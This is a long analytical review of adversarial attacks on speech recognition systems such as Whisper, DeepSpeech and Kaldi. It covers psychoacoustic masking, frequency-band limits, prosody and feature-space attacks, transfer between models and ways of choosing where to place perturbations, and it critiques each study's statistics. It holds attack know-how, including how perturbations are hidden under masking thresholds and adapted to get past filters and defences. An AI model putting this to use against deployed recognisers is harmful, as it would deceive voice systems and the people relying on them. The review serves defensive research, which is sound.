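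The window may also have covered less of each sound than the researchers intended. They chose 31 milliseconds to match the average phoneme length they report for their data. But 7,600 phonemes in 240 recordings is about 32 per recording, which at that length would last only one second. One of the sentences has eleven words, which at an average of 250 milliseconds per word would take almost three seconds. A typical phoneme was therefore probably closer to 80 or 90 milliseconds, and the window would have missed most of a long vowel.

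From the scores, Abdullah and colleagues conclude that altering one phoneme in a ten-word sentence makes Wit mistranscribe the next seven words and Google's service the next two. But the scores are averages, so they don't show how many words a typical sentence lost. A score of 0.36 could mean that a typical sentence lost about two-thirds of its words, or that about two-thirds of the sentences lost every word and the others lost none. The examples for Wit look more like the second case. It transcribed "she had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year" as "nope", and another sentence as "stop".

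The measure also doesn't show whether the errors come before or after the altered sound, because it ignores word order. In the printed examples, many come before it. Altering the "t" of "temper" in "the emperor had a mean temper" led Google's service to transcribe the sentence as "syempre Hanuman Temple". Altering a vowel in "choreographer" changed the two words before it but not the words after it, "must arbitrate". An error can spread in both directions when a recogniser uses later audio to interpret earlier audio.

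*GhostPrefix* argues that a CTC recogniser confines the influence of a short sound, yet Deep Speech 1, which uses CTC, scored only 0.40. The damage could have spread through its recurrent layers, which pass information from frame to frame, or through a separate language model that chooses between whole transcripts.

Abdullah and colleagues attribute the gap between the two versions of Deep Speech to differences in how they extract features. They mention in a footnote that their copy of Deep Speech 2 had no language model. Deep Speech 1 usually runs with one, so the missing language model may matter more than feature extraction.

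In the preprint, the researchers also measured how much an altered word disturbs each layer of Deep Speech 2. They divided the size of the change in each layer's output by the size of the original output. This relative change was greatest in the convolutional layers near the input and fell through the recurrent layers. Context therefore seems to have reduced the disturbance in that model, but enough remained to change the transcript.

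### Could listeners still understand the altered speech?

These results count as adversarial only if people can still understand the speech. Abdullah and colleagues tested this by playing a recorded conversation of about one minute over the phone to 61 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who transcribed what they heard. The word-level attack had altered parts of the conversation. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the altered audio and 0.98 for the unaltered audio.

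The difference had a p-value of 0.024. The researchers had set their significance level at 0.01 when they calculated the sample size, so they called the difference non-significant and concluded that the attack does not hinder comprehension. But a non-significant result does not show that there is no difference, and a strict threshold makes such a result more likely, which is a weakness when it is the result the researchers hope for.

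The published statistics match a count in which 60 people transcribed the unaltered audio correctly, 55 transcribed the altered audio correctly, and one person failed on both. In this reconstruction, five people did worse on the altered audio and nobody did better. An exact test on those five gives a p-value of about 0.06, so the evidence of harm is also weak. The data are compatible with a loss of accuracy anywhere from almost zero to roughly 15 percentage points.

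The paper separately reports 56 of 61 correct for the altered male voice and 61 of 61 for the altered female voice. These average 96%, which doesn't match the 0.90 in the test. The study suggests that most people could follow the altered conversation, but it can't show whether they would notice a single altered vowel more than a single altered consonant.

### What newer recognisers rely on

More recent studies have examined which parts of the audio a recogniser uses. *Echoes of Phonetics* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2025) does this for a recogniser with an autoregressive decoder and a Conformer encoder, which combines convolution with attention across the whole recording. The study started with 3,150 TIMIT recordings and kept the 2,191 that the model transcribed without error.

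The attribution method groups the cells of the mel spectrogram by energy, masks random selections of these groups 20,000 times and measures the effect on each predicted token. Tokens can be parts of words, so the researchers combined the token scores for each word. They then kept the highest-scoring 3% of cells and counted how many of a phoneme's frames contained at least one of these cells.

This share was almost always close to 100% for vowels. Sibilants were above the average for a whole word, while most other fricatives were below it. In stops, the release usually had full coverage, and the closure before it had less.

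The high-scoring cells also often coincided with features that phoneticians consider important. They included a vowel's first formant 71% of the time for men and 65% for women, and its second formant 74% and 72% of the time. They included the third formant about 47% of the time and the fourth about 29%. Among fricatives, they matched the strongest frequency of "sh" about three times in four, but that of "f" only 20% of the time for men and 8% for women.

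The study supports the idea that vowels matter to a modern recogniser, and its coverage score uses percentages to adjust for their length. But the study measures the effect of masking existing sound. A stop's closure contains very little sound to mask, so a low score is unsurprising, and an attacker could still do damage by adding noise to it. Fucci and colleagues also left out every sentence with an error, including those in which recognition was already fragile.

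A sound that a recogniser relies on heavily may not be a weak point if the recogniser can use other information instead. *Time Shuffle* (Deng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from keyword spotting, the task of detecting one of a fixed set of words. For the word "bird", the model relied mainly on the opening consonant and the vowel. When the researchers cut the recording into pieces and rearranged them, the model relied mainly on the vowel and the final "d", and still identified the word as "bird" with 97% confidence.

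Researchers tested speech recognisers by cutting the audio of each phoneme into pieces and shuffling them, while keeping the phonemes in order. The table gives the word error rate (WER) for three and five pieces per phoneme.

| Recogniser | Original audio | Three pieces | Five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 2.0% | 20% | 20% |
| Conformer | 2.0% | 24% | 30% |
| CRDNN (convolutional and recurrent layers) | 2.9% | 47% | 59% |

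Deng and colleagues conclude that models rely mainly on local features shorter than a phoneme. Their headline figure, 83.7% of the original accuracy retained on shuffled inputs, is an average over speech recognition, keyword spotting and speaker verification (checking who is talking). They give no speech recognition score for the milder test of shuffling larger segments, presumably because it changes the order of the words. They also count wav2vec 2.0 as retaining 81% of its performance when its WER rises from 2% to 20%, a tenfold increase in errors.

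Still, with three pieces, two of the three recognisers got at least three words in four right, which is a lot for speech that the researchers describe as unintelligible to people (they report no listening test in the main paper). If a phoneme lasts 80 or 90 milliseconds, a third of it is about as long as one 25-millisecond frame, so many frames would keep roughly the right frequencies and only appear in the wrong order. This should have little effect on a steady vowel, but it might put a stop's burst before its silence. The paper doesn't give error rates for each class of sound, which would test that prediction.

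Perturbations designed around local features also transferred better between recognisers. Untargeted perturbations built on wav2vec 2.0 with a basic gradient attack raised WER to 12.4% on the Conformer and 15.8% on CRDNN. When the perturbations also had to work on copies with shuffled phonemes, WER rose to 24.5% and 26.3%. This fits the idea that different recognisers all depend on very short stretches of sound, although they still transcribed most words correctly.

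### Are fricatives weaker in targeted attacks?

*Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack* (Dar, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measures whether a speaker-verification system still recognises the speaker's voice after an attack on DeepSpeech, not how easily each sound causes a transcription error. It reports that fricatives and affricates were especially unstable and that phrases rich in vowels held up well, but because of this difference in measurement, these findings don't directly contradict the vowel result.

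The sound classes also describe the phrase the attacker wanted DeepSpeech to write, and the original recording could contain entirely different sounds. The researchers took one recording from each of 109 speakers and tried to make DeepSpeech transcribe it as each of 16 target phrases, from "yes" to long sentences full of unusual words.

Even for speaker identity, the length of the target phrase seems to matter more than its sounds. One verification system still recognised 99% of speakers when the target was "shhh she sees the sea fish", which is full of fricatives, and 100% when it was "Do go big bag dig", which is full of stops. It recognised 91% with "the quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog" and 44% with a much longer sentence. The longest targets also had louder perturbations, with an SNR of around 15 dB in the worst cases.

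Dar and colleagues say that attacks tend to move vowels towards the middle of the vowel range and replace one consonant with another. They don't report how often each confusion occurred, so their study provides little evidence about which sounds are easiest for an untargeted attack to disrupt.

### Long words and common words

Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2021), in *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*, looked at whole words. Their system listens to the last two seconds of speech and generates a perturbation for the speech that comes next. The perturbation raised DeepSpeech's word error rate from 11.3% to 80.2%, while random noise with the same peak limit raised it only to 12.8%. People transcribing the speech made only 4% more errors with the perturbation present.

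Chiquier and colleagues compared DeepSpeech's accuracy on each word with and without their attack. Common words, such as "the", "our" and "they", were the hardest to disrupt, and longer words generally lost more accuracy than shorter ones. "Remembered" became almost unrecognisable, while "held" and "often" were unaffected. The researchers suggest that long words may have more structure over time for the attack to predict.

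There is a simpler explanation. DeepSpeech writes letters, and one wrong letter makes the whole word wrong. If each of a word's n letters fails independently with probability p, the chance of an error is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each letter independently has a 20% chance of being transcribed wrongly, a three-letter word fails 49% of the time and a ten-letter word 89%. Letter errors aren't independent in practice, but long words would look easier to disrupt even if every sound in them were equally robust. Long words also give a continuous perturbation more time to act.

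Length and frequency are also hard to separate, because the most common English words are mostly short. Common words may have an additional advantage, since they appear often in training data and a recogniser can predict many of them from context. Recognisers are probably less accurate on uncommon words to begin with, which leaves less accuracy to lose. Accuracy on these words still fell more, which makes the frequency effect somewhat more convincing.

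Chiquier and colleagues point out that common words carry little information, so an attacker loses little by failing to disrupt them. This is true of "the", but "not" and "off" are also short and common, and they can reverse the meaning of a command. An attack that disrupts most of the long words could still leave these two intact.

Adding a language model lowered WER on clean speech from 11.3% to 9.6%, but raised it from 80.2% to 87.6% on speech altered by this attack. The language model was turning non-existent words into pairs of real ones, which added to the word count. The character error rate fell slightly, from 51.4% to 49.0%, so the text was a little closer to the original letter by letter even though more of the words were wrong. A similar effect may have contributed to Deep Speech 1's low score in the single-sound test.

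### Does the language matter?

Almost all of this evidence concerns English. *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (Markert, Mirdita and Böttinger, 2022) compared English and German versions of DeepSpeech using Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack. The four experiments had 40 attack scenarios each, with targets that were unrelated to the original, longer than it, shorter than it, or a negated version of it.

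The first attack succeeded sooner against the German version than the English one in all four experiments, and with quieter perturbations in three of them. The difference largely disappeared with a second attack, which was also designed to keep the perturbation below the masking threshold. Only four of the second attack's sixteen comparisons were statistically significant, and in three of those English was the more vulnerable language.

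In a fifth experiment, the researchers changed one simple vowel, one diphthong (a vowel that glides from one quality to another, as in "boy") or one consonant in the target phrase, so that "can" might become "con". This seemed to take less work in English than in German. They think the difference may arise because German spelling follows pronunciation more closely. With seven examples per type of sound, they ran no statistical tests.

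The two recognisers differed in training data and accuracy as well as language. The English one had about 1,000 hours of training speech and a language model built from 220 million sentences. The German one had about 160 hours and 8 million sentences, and its WER without an attack was 15.1%, compared with 8.3% for English. Markert and colleagues argue that the difference in WER alone can't explain their results, since German was easier to attack in one way and often harder in the other. But they tested only one model per language, so any of these differences could be responsible. Comparing several models with similar training data and accuracy in each language would better show whether German sounds or spelling play any part.

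## Which frequencies and which kinds of change do most damage?

The evidence is clearer about kinds of change than about frequencies. Optimised perturbations do far more damage than random noise of the same strength, and changes to the speech itself can survive defences that remove most of the effect of added noise. No frequency band clearly stands out as the most vulnerable. Limiting one older recogniser to frequencies up to 3,000 Hz made attacks harder, but more than half still worked. Some attacks put their energy where people are least likely to hear it, which may not be where the recogniser is most vulnerable.

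### How a loud sound hides a quiet one

A loud sound can make quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. This is called frequency masking, and MP3 compression uses it to discard parts of a recording that nobody would hear. A loud sound can also mask sounds that come shortly before or after it. *Dompteur* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) explains that hearing takes up to a few hundred milliseconds to recover from a loud sound, and that the masking just before the sound starts is much weaker.

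To calculate the masking threshold in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples (128 milliseconds) and measure the power at each frequency in decibels, with the strongest frequency set to 96 dB.

The next step is to find maskers, which are peaks in the spectrum that people could hear in silence and that are the strongest sound within half a Bark of their own frequency. (The Bark scale measures frequency in steps based on human hearing.) Each masker raises the hearing threshold at frequencies around it, and the effect shrinks with distance in frequency. Adding the effects of all the maskers to the threshold in silence gives one threshold for each frequency in each window.

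Suppose a vowel has a formant at 70 dB that raises the hearing threshold to 45 dB at a nearby frequency, where the speech itself is only 30 dB. Noise at 44 dB would be inaudible there, but it would raise the total level to about 44 dB, changing one of the recogniser's inputs by 14 dB.

A pause masks much less noise because, with no loud sound nearby, the masking threshold is low and even faint noise may be audible. The closure of a stop consonant is also quiet, but a 128-millisecond window often includes part of the adjacent vowel, which can raise the threshold.

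### How an attack uses the threshold

Qin and colleagues' attack searches for a perturbation that minimises

error term + α × masking penalty

The error term is small when the recogniser writes the attacker's chosen sentence. The masking penalty is the average, over all frequencies, of

max(perturbation level − masking threshold, 0)

If the thresholds at three frequencies are 45, 30 and 12 dB and the perturbation's levels are 44, 35 and 13 dB, the excesses are 0, 5 and 1 dB, and the penalty is their mean, 2 dB. Noise below the threshold adds nothing to the penalty, however close to the threshold it is.

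The search first finds a fairly small perturbation that produces the target sentence. It then removes the cap on the perturbation's peak and reshapes the perturbation to fit under the threshold. The weight α rises while the attack succeeds and falls when it fails.

The recogniser affects only the error term. The threshold depends only on the recording, so it would be the same for any model. This means the search for the model's weak points is mainly limited to places where noise is hard to hear. Even if a recording were most vulnerable during a pause, the penalty would push the perturbation towards the louder speech around it. A plot of a masked attack's energy would therefore tend to highlight loud vowels even if the recogniser were equally sensitive everywhere.

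The logarithm in the recogniser's input is another reason to expect weak points outside the places where noise is best hidden. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, attacked a recogniser that, like Whisper, takes this logarithm. The same small amount of noise therefore changes its input far more where the speech is quiet. Masking hides the most noise around loud sounds, so it can hide noise at these sensitive quiet frequencies only when they lie close to a loud one, as in the vowel example.

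### What hiding the noise costs

Schönherr and colleagues tested their attack on Kaldi, a widely used toolkit from before Whisper. Kaldi's neural network estimates which speech sound each frame contains, and a separate search finds the most likely words. They measured WER against the attacker's target sentence, so a low WER means a successful attack.

Without a masking limit, the word error rate (WER) against the attack's target sentence was 1.43%. When the attack had to keep its noise within 20 dB of the masking threshold, WER rose to 64.29%. These attacks spread the sounds of the target sentence evenly over the recording. Fitting their timing to the original audio reduced WER to 36.43% and made the noise less audible, so the timing of the noise mattered as well as its frequency.

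The next table shows the effect of tightening the limit, with the improved timing and a fixed number of search steps. The last column is Schönherr and colleagues' measure of how far the noise exceeded the threshold on average.

| Allowed excess over the threshold | WER against the target sentence | Audible noise |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.1% | 10.1 dB |
| 50 dB | 7.0% | 6.7 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.1% | 6.5 dB |
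| 30 dB | 16.4% | 5.9 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.4% | 5.5 dB |
| 10 dB | 92.7% | 4.7 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.2% | 3.1 dB |

Hiding the noise made the attack's search slower and less reliable but seldom impossible. Much of its apparent failure under the strictest limits came from too little search time. In another test with up to ten times as many steps, the attack produced the exact target sentence in at least 91 of 100 cases at every limit tried, including 0 dB.

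Masking didn't make the noise completely inaudible. In one test, 22 people transcribed the original recordings with a word error rate of 12.59% and the attacked ones with a rate of 12.61%, and none of them made out the hidden sentence. But in 27 other sets of ratings comparing sound quality, the attacked versions usually scored below the originals, though they scored higher than versions made without masking.

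A year later, Qin and colleagues reported that their attack made Lingvo, a Google recogniser with an autoregressive decoder, output the chosen sentence for all 1,000 recordings. The contrast with Kaldi is partly due to what each attack held fixed. Qin and colleagues relaxed the masking penalty whenever the attack failed, so they could keep the success rate high by letting some noise become audible.

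Their listeners still found the noise hard to notice. The table compares it with the noise from Carlini and Wagner's attack, which doesn't use masking.

| Audio | Heard noise in a single clip | Judged identical to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 19% | 85% |
| Masked attack | 23% | 76% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 66% | 24% |

Neither attack worked at all when the researchers simulated playing the audio in a room, although Lingvo still transcribed ordinary speech with a WER of 15%. Training the perturbations across many simulated rooms raised success to over 60% without masking and to about 50% with it, but listeners heard noise in 83% of the masked clips, compared with 6% of the originals. The nearly inaudible perturbations seem to depend on fine details that echoes destroy.

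### Can a recogniser do without inaudible sound?

If inaudible sound were the main weakness, removing it should stop most attacks. Eisenhofer and colleagues tested this with Dompteur, a version of Kaldi retrained on audio with everything below the masking threshold removed. They could also raise the cut-off by a chosen margin to remove some audible sound. Most versions also excluded frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz.

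Speech could be recognized almost as accurately without the deleted sound. Dompteur had a WER of 6.10% on filtered speech, compared with 5.90% for ordinary Kaldi on unfiltered speech. Ordinary Kaldi's WER rose to 8.74% on filtered speech. Eisenhofer and colleagues take this rise as evidence that Kaldi relies heavily on inaudible information, but it could also have occurred because Kaldi had not been trained on spectra with so many gaps.

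They then attacked both systems with full knowledge of the filter, trying to make the systems transcribe 50 recordings as "send secret financial report". The table gives the best result from four versions of the search. The SNR is averaged over 16-millisecond segments of the successful attacks.

| Recogniser and attack | Successful attacks | SNR | WER on normal speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, noise not hidden | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB | 5.90% |
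| Kaldi, noise hidden by masking | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB | 5.90% |
| Dompteur, no margin | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB | 6.10% |
| Dompteur, 6 dB margin | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB | 6.45% |
| Dompteur, 12 dB margin | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB | 7.37% |
| Dompteur, 14 dB margin | None | – | 7.83% |

Deleting only the inaudible sound didn't prevent any of the attacks, though the perturbations had to be just 2.4 dB stronger than the unhidden ones that worked on Kaldi. On Kaldi itself, the attack succeeded less often when the perturbations had to be hidden. Both results suggest that inaudible sound is a convenient place for an attacker to put perturbations but not the recogniser's main weak point.

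The larger margins worked much better, but they deleted sounds that people can hear and made ordinary recognition worse. Eisenhofer and colleagues report that attackers needed noise 24 dB stronger on average against Dompteur. That figure compares 37 successful attacks on Kaldi with only two on the version with a 12 dB margin, so it is a rough guide to how loud a typical attack must be. In a listening test with 355 people, the attacks on Dompteur were significantly more noticeable than those on Kaldi.

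### Which frequency bands help an attacker?

In another experiment, Eisenhofer and colleagues turned off the masking filter and varied the range of frequencies that the recogniser could use. They attacked each version with 20 recordings, and the attacker again knew about the limits.

| Frequencies available | Successful attacks | SNR | WER on normal speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300–7,000 Hz | 18 of 20 | 7.8 dB | 5.90% |
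| 300–5,000 Hz | 18 of 20 | 7.6 dB | 5.94% |
| 300–3,000 Hz | 11 of 20 | 7.3 dB | 6.40% |
| 500–7,000 Hz | 20 of 20 | 8.5 dB | 6.50% |
| 500–5,000 Hz | 17 of 20 | 7.9 dB | 6.33% |
| 500–3,000 Hz | 12 of 20 | 7.4 dB | 7.09% |

Removing the 5,000–7,000 Hz band made little difference, but also removing the 3,000–5,000 Hz band made the attack fail on five to seven more of the 20 recordings. This recogniser's input frequencies are evenly spaced, so each step removed the same number of inputs, which suggests that the 3,000–5,000 Hz band was more useful to the attacker. However, the second step also left the attacker with a narrower range to work in, and 20 recordings are too few to separate these explanations. Removing the 300–500 Hz band had no consistent effect.

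The experiment measures how well an attack can adapt when a band is missing, not how much damage a given amount of noise does in that band. Measuring that damage would require adding noise of equal energy to one band at a time, and the result would depend partly on the speech. Speech is generally weaker at high frequencies, so equal energy there produces a lower SNR and a larger change in the logarithm. The bands could therefore rank differently if the noise were made equally audible in each one instead.

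A test with a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, gives some evidence about which frequencies matter in attacks on Whisper. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the filter as a defence against the short sound that Raina and colleagues had designed to empty Whisper's transcripts. Without the filter, the sound raised the WER of Whisper small to 99.5%. With the filter, the WER was 7.5%, barely above the 6.5% for filtered speech without an attack.

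The sound may stop working after almost any change to its waveform, not just the removal of high frequencies. AudioPure, a defence that tries to clean the audio with a generative model, also reduced the WER, to 6.8%. The attacker hadn't adapted to the filter, and the Kaldi results show that an attacker who does adapt can often succeed using the remaining frequencies.

### Why optimised noise does more damage than random noise

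Chiquier and colleagues' perturbation did far more damage to DeepSpeech's transcripts than random noise with the same peak limit. A simplified calculation shows how such a large gap can arise. Suppose changing sample i by a small amount changes the recogniser's error score by gᵢ times that amount, and no sample may change by more than ε. An attacker who knows every gᵢ can push each sample in the harmful direction, which raises the score by

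ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_N|)

Random noise moves some samples in the harmful direction and others in the opposite one, so most of the effects cancel. If all the gᵢ have the same size and each sample moves by ε in a random direction, the typical total effect is √N times smaller than if an attacker moved every sample by ε in the harmful direction. For one second of audio with 16,000 samples, √N is about 126. Real recognisers respond to larger changes in more complicated ways, but the calculation explains why resistance to random noise offers little protection against an attacker.

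*There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022) reports that Whisper handles random noise very well, but that white-box attacks fooled every size of the model on a large majority of recordings. Whisper was no more robust to untargeted attacks than earlier recognisers.

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for testing environmental and adversarial noise under similar conditions. Its 114 scenarios also include accents, echo, filtering and changes of speed. It adds recorded environmental noise at SNRs of 10, 20, 30 and 40 dB, and sets the limits on adversarial perturbations within the same range. Some perturbations target one recording, and others are universal.

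Whisper was the most robust model on average, and larger models tended to do better than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones had much more training data. This ranking is compatible with the earlier finding because adversarial attacks are only one of the benchmark's six categories. Adversarial noise and ordinary noise also test different things even at equal SNR, since every model can receive the same recording of traffic, but researchers have to compute a separate adversarial perturbation for each model.

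### Changing the speech instead of adding noise

An attack can also alter the speech itself without adding noise. Abdullah and colleagues did this by deleting weak components. *SMACK* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2023) changed the speaker's prosody (intonation, rhythm and loudness).

Prosody varies a lot in ordinary speech. In one example, the word "tell" lasted 167 milliseconds in an angry voice and 225 in a sad one. SMACK uses a generative model to produce versions of a recording with different prosody while trying to preserve the voice and the words. It searches for a version that the recogniser transcribes as the attacker's chosen text, with access only to the recogniser's transcripts. The search accounts for phonetic similarity because recognisers more readily confuse words that sound alike.

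The attack succeeded 84.9% of the time on average across five recognisers, some of them commercial. Most of the 168 people in a listening study found its audio more natural than that of two attacks that add noise.

SNR is a poor way to compare SMACK with those attacks. If a new version of a sentence is slightly slower than the original, the two waveforms soon become misaligned, and subtracting one from the other leaves a "perturbation" about as strong as the speech, even though people may still hear the same sentence. The change also affects many moments and frequencies at once, so the success rate can't be used to tell which of them were vulnerable.

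Liao and colleagues went further and altered a learned description of the speech. They passed each recording through WavLM, a network that represents every short stretch of speech as a list of numbers capturing its sounds and other properties. They then searched for changes to these numbers, of up to 10% overall, that made Whisper small less likely to write the correct transcript. They turned the altered numbers back into sound with a vocoder, a network built for that purpose.

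They compared this feature attack with several others. A limit on the waveform would mean different things for different methods, so they instead required a minimum score on three automatic measures of speech quality. The table shows part of their results for Whisper small on English audiobooks. PGD and VMI-FGSM add optimised noise to each recording. Adversarial training means training the recogniser on attacked speech.

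| Attack | WER, no defence | WER, adversarial training | WER, low-pass filter | WER, AudioPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 5.7% | 6.5% | 6.2% |
| PGD | 61.1% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 8.4% |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.8% | 30.3% | 42.0% | 42.4% |
| Sound that empties the transcript | 99.5% | 6.1% | 7.5% | 6.8% |
| Feature attack | 75.4% | 71.3% | 68.4% | 70.9% |

The feature attack still did damage under defences that removed most of the effect of the other attacks, although it was not the most damaging attack without a defence. These defences were designed mainly for noise added to the waveform, so the results don't show how a recogniser trained on this kind of altered speech would perform. The advantage was also smaller with another defence, WaveGuard, where the WER was 57.0% for the feature attack and 55.4% for VMI-FGSM.

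The attack also transferred well to other recognisers. On average, it caused a WER 26.6 percentage points higher than the strongest competing attack did. Perturbations designed on Whisper small produced a WER of 53% on a large Whisper model, 40% on HuBERT and 42% on wav2vec 2.0. By contrast, the noise from Xie and colleagues' live attack had almost no effect when they moved it from CTC recognisers to Whisper small. Liao and colleagues suggest that different recognisers depend on similar phonetic information, even when they respond differently to individual samples of the waveform.

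Passing speech through the vocoder is unlikely to be the main cause of the errors. In a control without the part of the search that aims to cause errors, the WER was only 6.6%. Ten volunteers understood the attacked speech well, transcribing it with a WER of 5.47%, and judged 86% of attacked recordings indistinguishable from the originals.

A strong attack on Whisper does not require large amounts of high-frequency energy. The search penalised energy above 6,000 Hz, to avoid unnatural artefacts, and still found damaging changes. Removing the penalty made the attack weaker.

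In a small test, the researchers played 100 perturbed sentences through a loudspeaker and recorded them on smartphones. The word error rate was 78%, compared with 7% for unperturbed speech. Without training on simulated rooms, Qin and colleagues' masked perturbations had all failed there, though they were also meant to produce a particular sentence, which is harder.

### Does the size of a change matter more than its aim?

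Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *SOUNDBREAK*, conclude that speech recognisers respond mainly to the size of a perturbation and much less to what the attacker optimised it to do. They trained perturbations with six objectives, and a seventh that combined them, and tested them on Whisper large-v2. The perturbations that distorted the audio most also raised word error rate most. Two succeeded in over 97% of cases, while those aimed at a model's attention or internal states had little effect.

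However, the researchers trained these perturbations on VideoLLaMA2, a model that answers questions about videos, rather than on Whisper. Some of the training objectives had nothing to do with speech, such as reducing the model's attention to the picture. Adversarial noise often transfers poorly between models, so it is unsurprising that these perturbations affected Whisper much as ordinary noise might.

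The two perturbations with success rates above 97% were also very loud. By the paper's measure of SNR, the one that made VideoLLaMA2's correct answers less likely had about 14 times the power of the original audio, and the one that disrupted the audio encoder had about 1.5 times the power. Another perturbation was less than 1 dB weaker than the one that disrupted the encoder, but it did little to Whisper. If the levels were similar in the Whisper test, that small difference in strength is unlikely to explain the large difference in success. Targeting an encoder may have mattered, even though the encoder belonged to another model.

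The attacker's objective has a clearer effect in attacks designed for Whisper itself. In *GhostPrefix*, a sound added before the speech did far more damage to Whisper large-v3 when the researchers trained the sound to disrupt the encoder than when they trained it to change the output tokens. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* reports that an added sound can be harder to notice if the attacker aims to suppress only part of the transcript.

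The appropriate measure of damage also depends on the attack's objective. Liao and colleagues' comparison of attacks included SlothSpeech, which is designed to make a recogniser unusable by overloading it. It produced a WER of only 39.5% on undefended Whisper small, the lowest in the comparison. But WER doesn't measure how much longer the recogniser takes to finish, so it could underestimate the disruption from this kind of attack.

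## How are vulnerable positions found, and how exact must placement be?

Researchers look for vulnerable positions by silencing pieces of a recording, calculating how strongly each sample affects the output, or trying out perturbations and keeping those that change the transcript. In a comparison on older recognisers, choosing positions improved the sound quality of the attacked speech more than it increased the number of errors, and random positions were competitive with chosen ones. How precisely a perturbation must be timed depends on how it works. A quiet one tailored to a recording may fail if it shifts by even less than a millisecond, while a sound that the attacker planted during the recogniser's training can still work despite larger timing errors.

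### Silencing one piece at a time

Occlusion requires no access to the model's internals. A researcher has the model transcribe the original recording, replaces one piece with silence, and has the model transcribe it again. The researcher then restores that piece and repeats the process with the next. The table shows invented results for a 1.2-second recording of "please call me at nine", divided into eight 150-millisecond pieces.

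| Silenced piece | Sounds in it | Transcript | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start of "please" | lease call me at nine | 20% |
| 2 | End of "please" | please call me at nine | 0% |
| 3 | Most of "call" | please me at nine | 20% |
| 4 | End of "call", start of "me" | please call me at nine | 0% |
| 5 | End of "me", start of "at" | please call meet nine | 40% |
| 6 | End of "at" | please call me at nine | 0% |
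| 7 | Start of "nine" | please call me at nine | 0% |
| 8 | End of "nine" | please call me at night | 20% |

By this test, pieces 1, 3, 5 and 8 matter, and piece 5 matters most. But a piece that scores zero may still matter. The recogniser may have inferred the start of "nine" from its ending and the words before it, in which case silencing pieces 7 and 8 together could delete the word. Testing every pair would take another 28 transcriptions here, and over 11,000 for a recording with 150 pieces.

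The length of the removed pieces also affects the result. A 150-millisecond piece can contain a consonant and part of a vowel, so the test can't show which of them mattered for recognition. Shorter pieces would locate the sound more precisely, but removing one might not take out enough audio to change the transcript.

The example also shows why a selection method needs a random control. Picking four of the eight pieces at random would include at least one of the four sensitive pieces 69 times out of 70, and two on average.

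### Calculating the effect of small changes

With full access to a model, a researcher can calculate a gradient, which measures how quickly the error score changes as each audio sample changes. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for the whole recording, whereas occlusion needs a new transcription for each piece of audio tested. Raina and colleagues used a gradient-based measure to compare Whisper's sensitivity to their added sound with its sensitivity to the speech that followed.

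The gradient also indicates how much an attacker could gain by choosing positions. Let gᵢ again be the rate for sample i, and suppose the attack has an energy cap of ε. For a small ε, the most damaging perturbation is proportional to the gradient, and it raises the error score by

ε × √(g₁² + g₂² + … + g_N²)

If the attacker can change only some of the samples, only those samples count in the sum. If a tenth of the recording accounts for half of the total, putting all the energy there would keep √0.5, or about 71%, of the full effect. A random tenth would typically account for a tenth of the total and keep about 32%. If every sample had the same gᵢ, no choice would be better than a random one.

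A peak cap limits the perturbation at each moment separately, so altering fewer positions can't make the best possible attack more damaging. It may still make the attacked audio sound better or speed up the search.

### Does choosing frames do more damage?

Wu and Rajan (2022), in *Catch Me If You Can*, compared the effects of altering selected frames, an equal number of random frames, and all frames. They tested DeepSpeech, Sphinx and Google's speech service, which all predate Whisper. To select frames, they silenced each one in turn and chose every frame that changed the transcript when silenced.

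The two main methods tested for altering a frame did not query the recogniser. One deleted sound below the masking threshold, and the other raised that sound to the threshold. A third method also raised it, but reconstructed the waveform less accurately and gave poor sound quality.

The table gives their results for 200 recordings from Common Voice, a collection of sentences read aloud by volunteers. PESQ is an automatic score of sound quality relative to the original, from −0.5 to 4.5. Wu and Rajan count a score above 3 as good.

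| Change | Frames altered | WER, DeepSpeech | WER, Sphinx | WER, Google | PESQ | Time per recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Selected | 39% | 40% | 36% | 4.29 | 154 s |
| Deletion | All | 44% | 50% | 38% | 3.13 | 2.5 s |
| Raising to threshold | Selected | 41% | 41% | 39% | 3.93 | 155 s |
| Raising to threshold | All | 44% | 47% | 40% | 3.22 | 3.5 s |

Altering only the selected frames preserved much more of the sound quality and, on DeepSpeech and Google's service, still caused most of the errors that altering every frame did. It also took about 150 seconds longer per recording, because selecting the frames required transcribing a new version of the recording for every frame. Altering every frame is therefore the better choice for an attacker who only wants to cause errors.

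Altering random frames usually produced the lowest WER and the highest quality, while altering selected frames gave results between those for random frames and all frames on both measures. Selection therefore found frames that mattered more than average, but altering them also reduced quality more. To compare the trade-offs between WER and quality, Wu and Rajan counted the attacked recordings that no other attacked recording beat on both measures. In one comparison, which used DeepSpeech, Common Voice and raising to the threshold, 25 of these recordings had selected frames altered, 15 had random frames altered and one had all frames altered. They report the same trend for the other combinations and conclude that selected frames offer the best trade-off.

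That is a reasonable reading, but 15 out of 41 is a high share for a method that doesn't use the recogniser. The count also measures damage only roughly, because the recording with the best quality would qualify even if its transcript had hardly changed.

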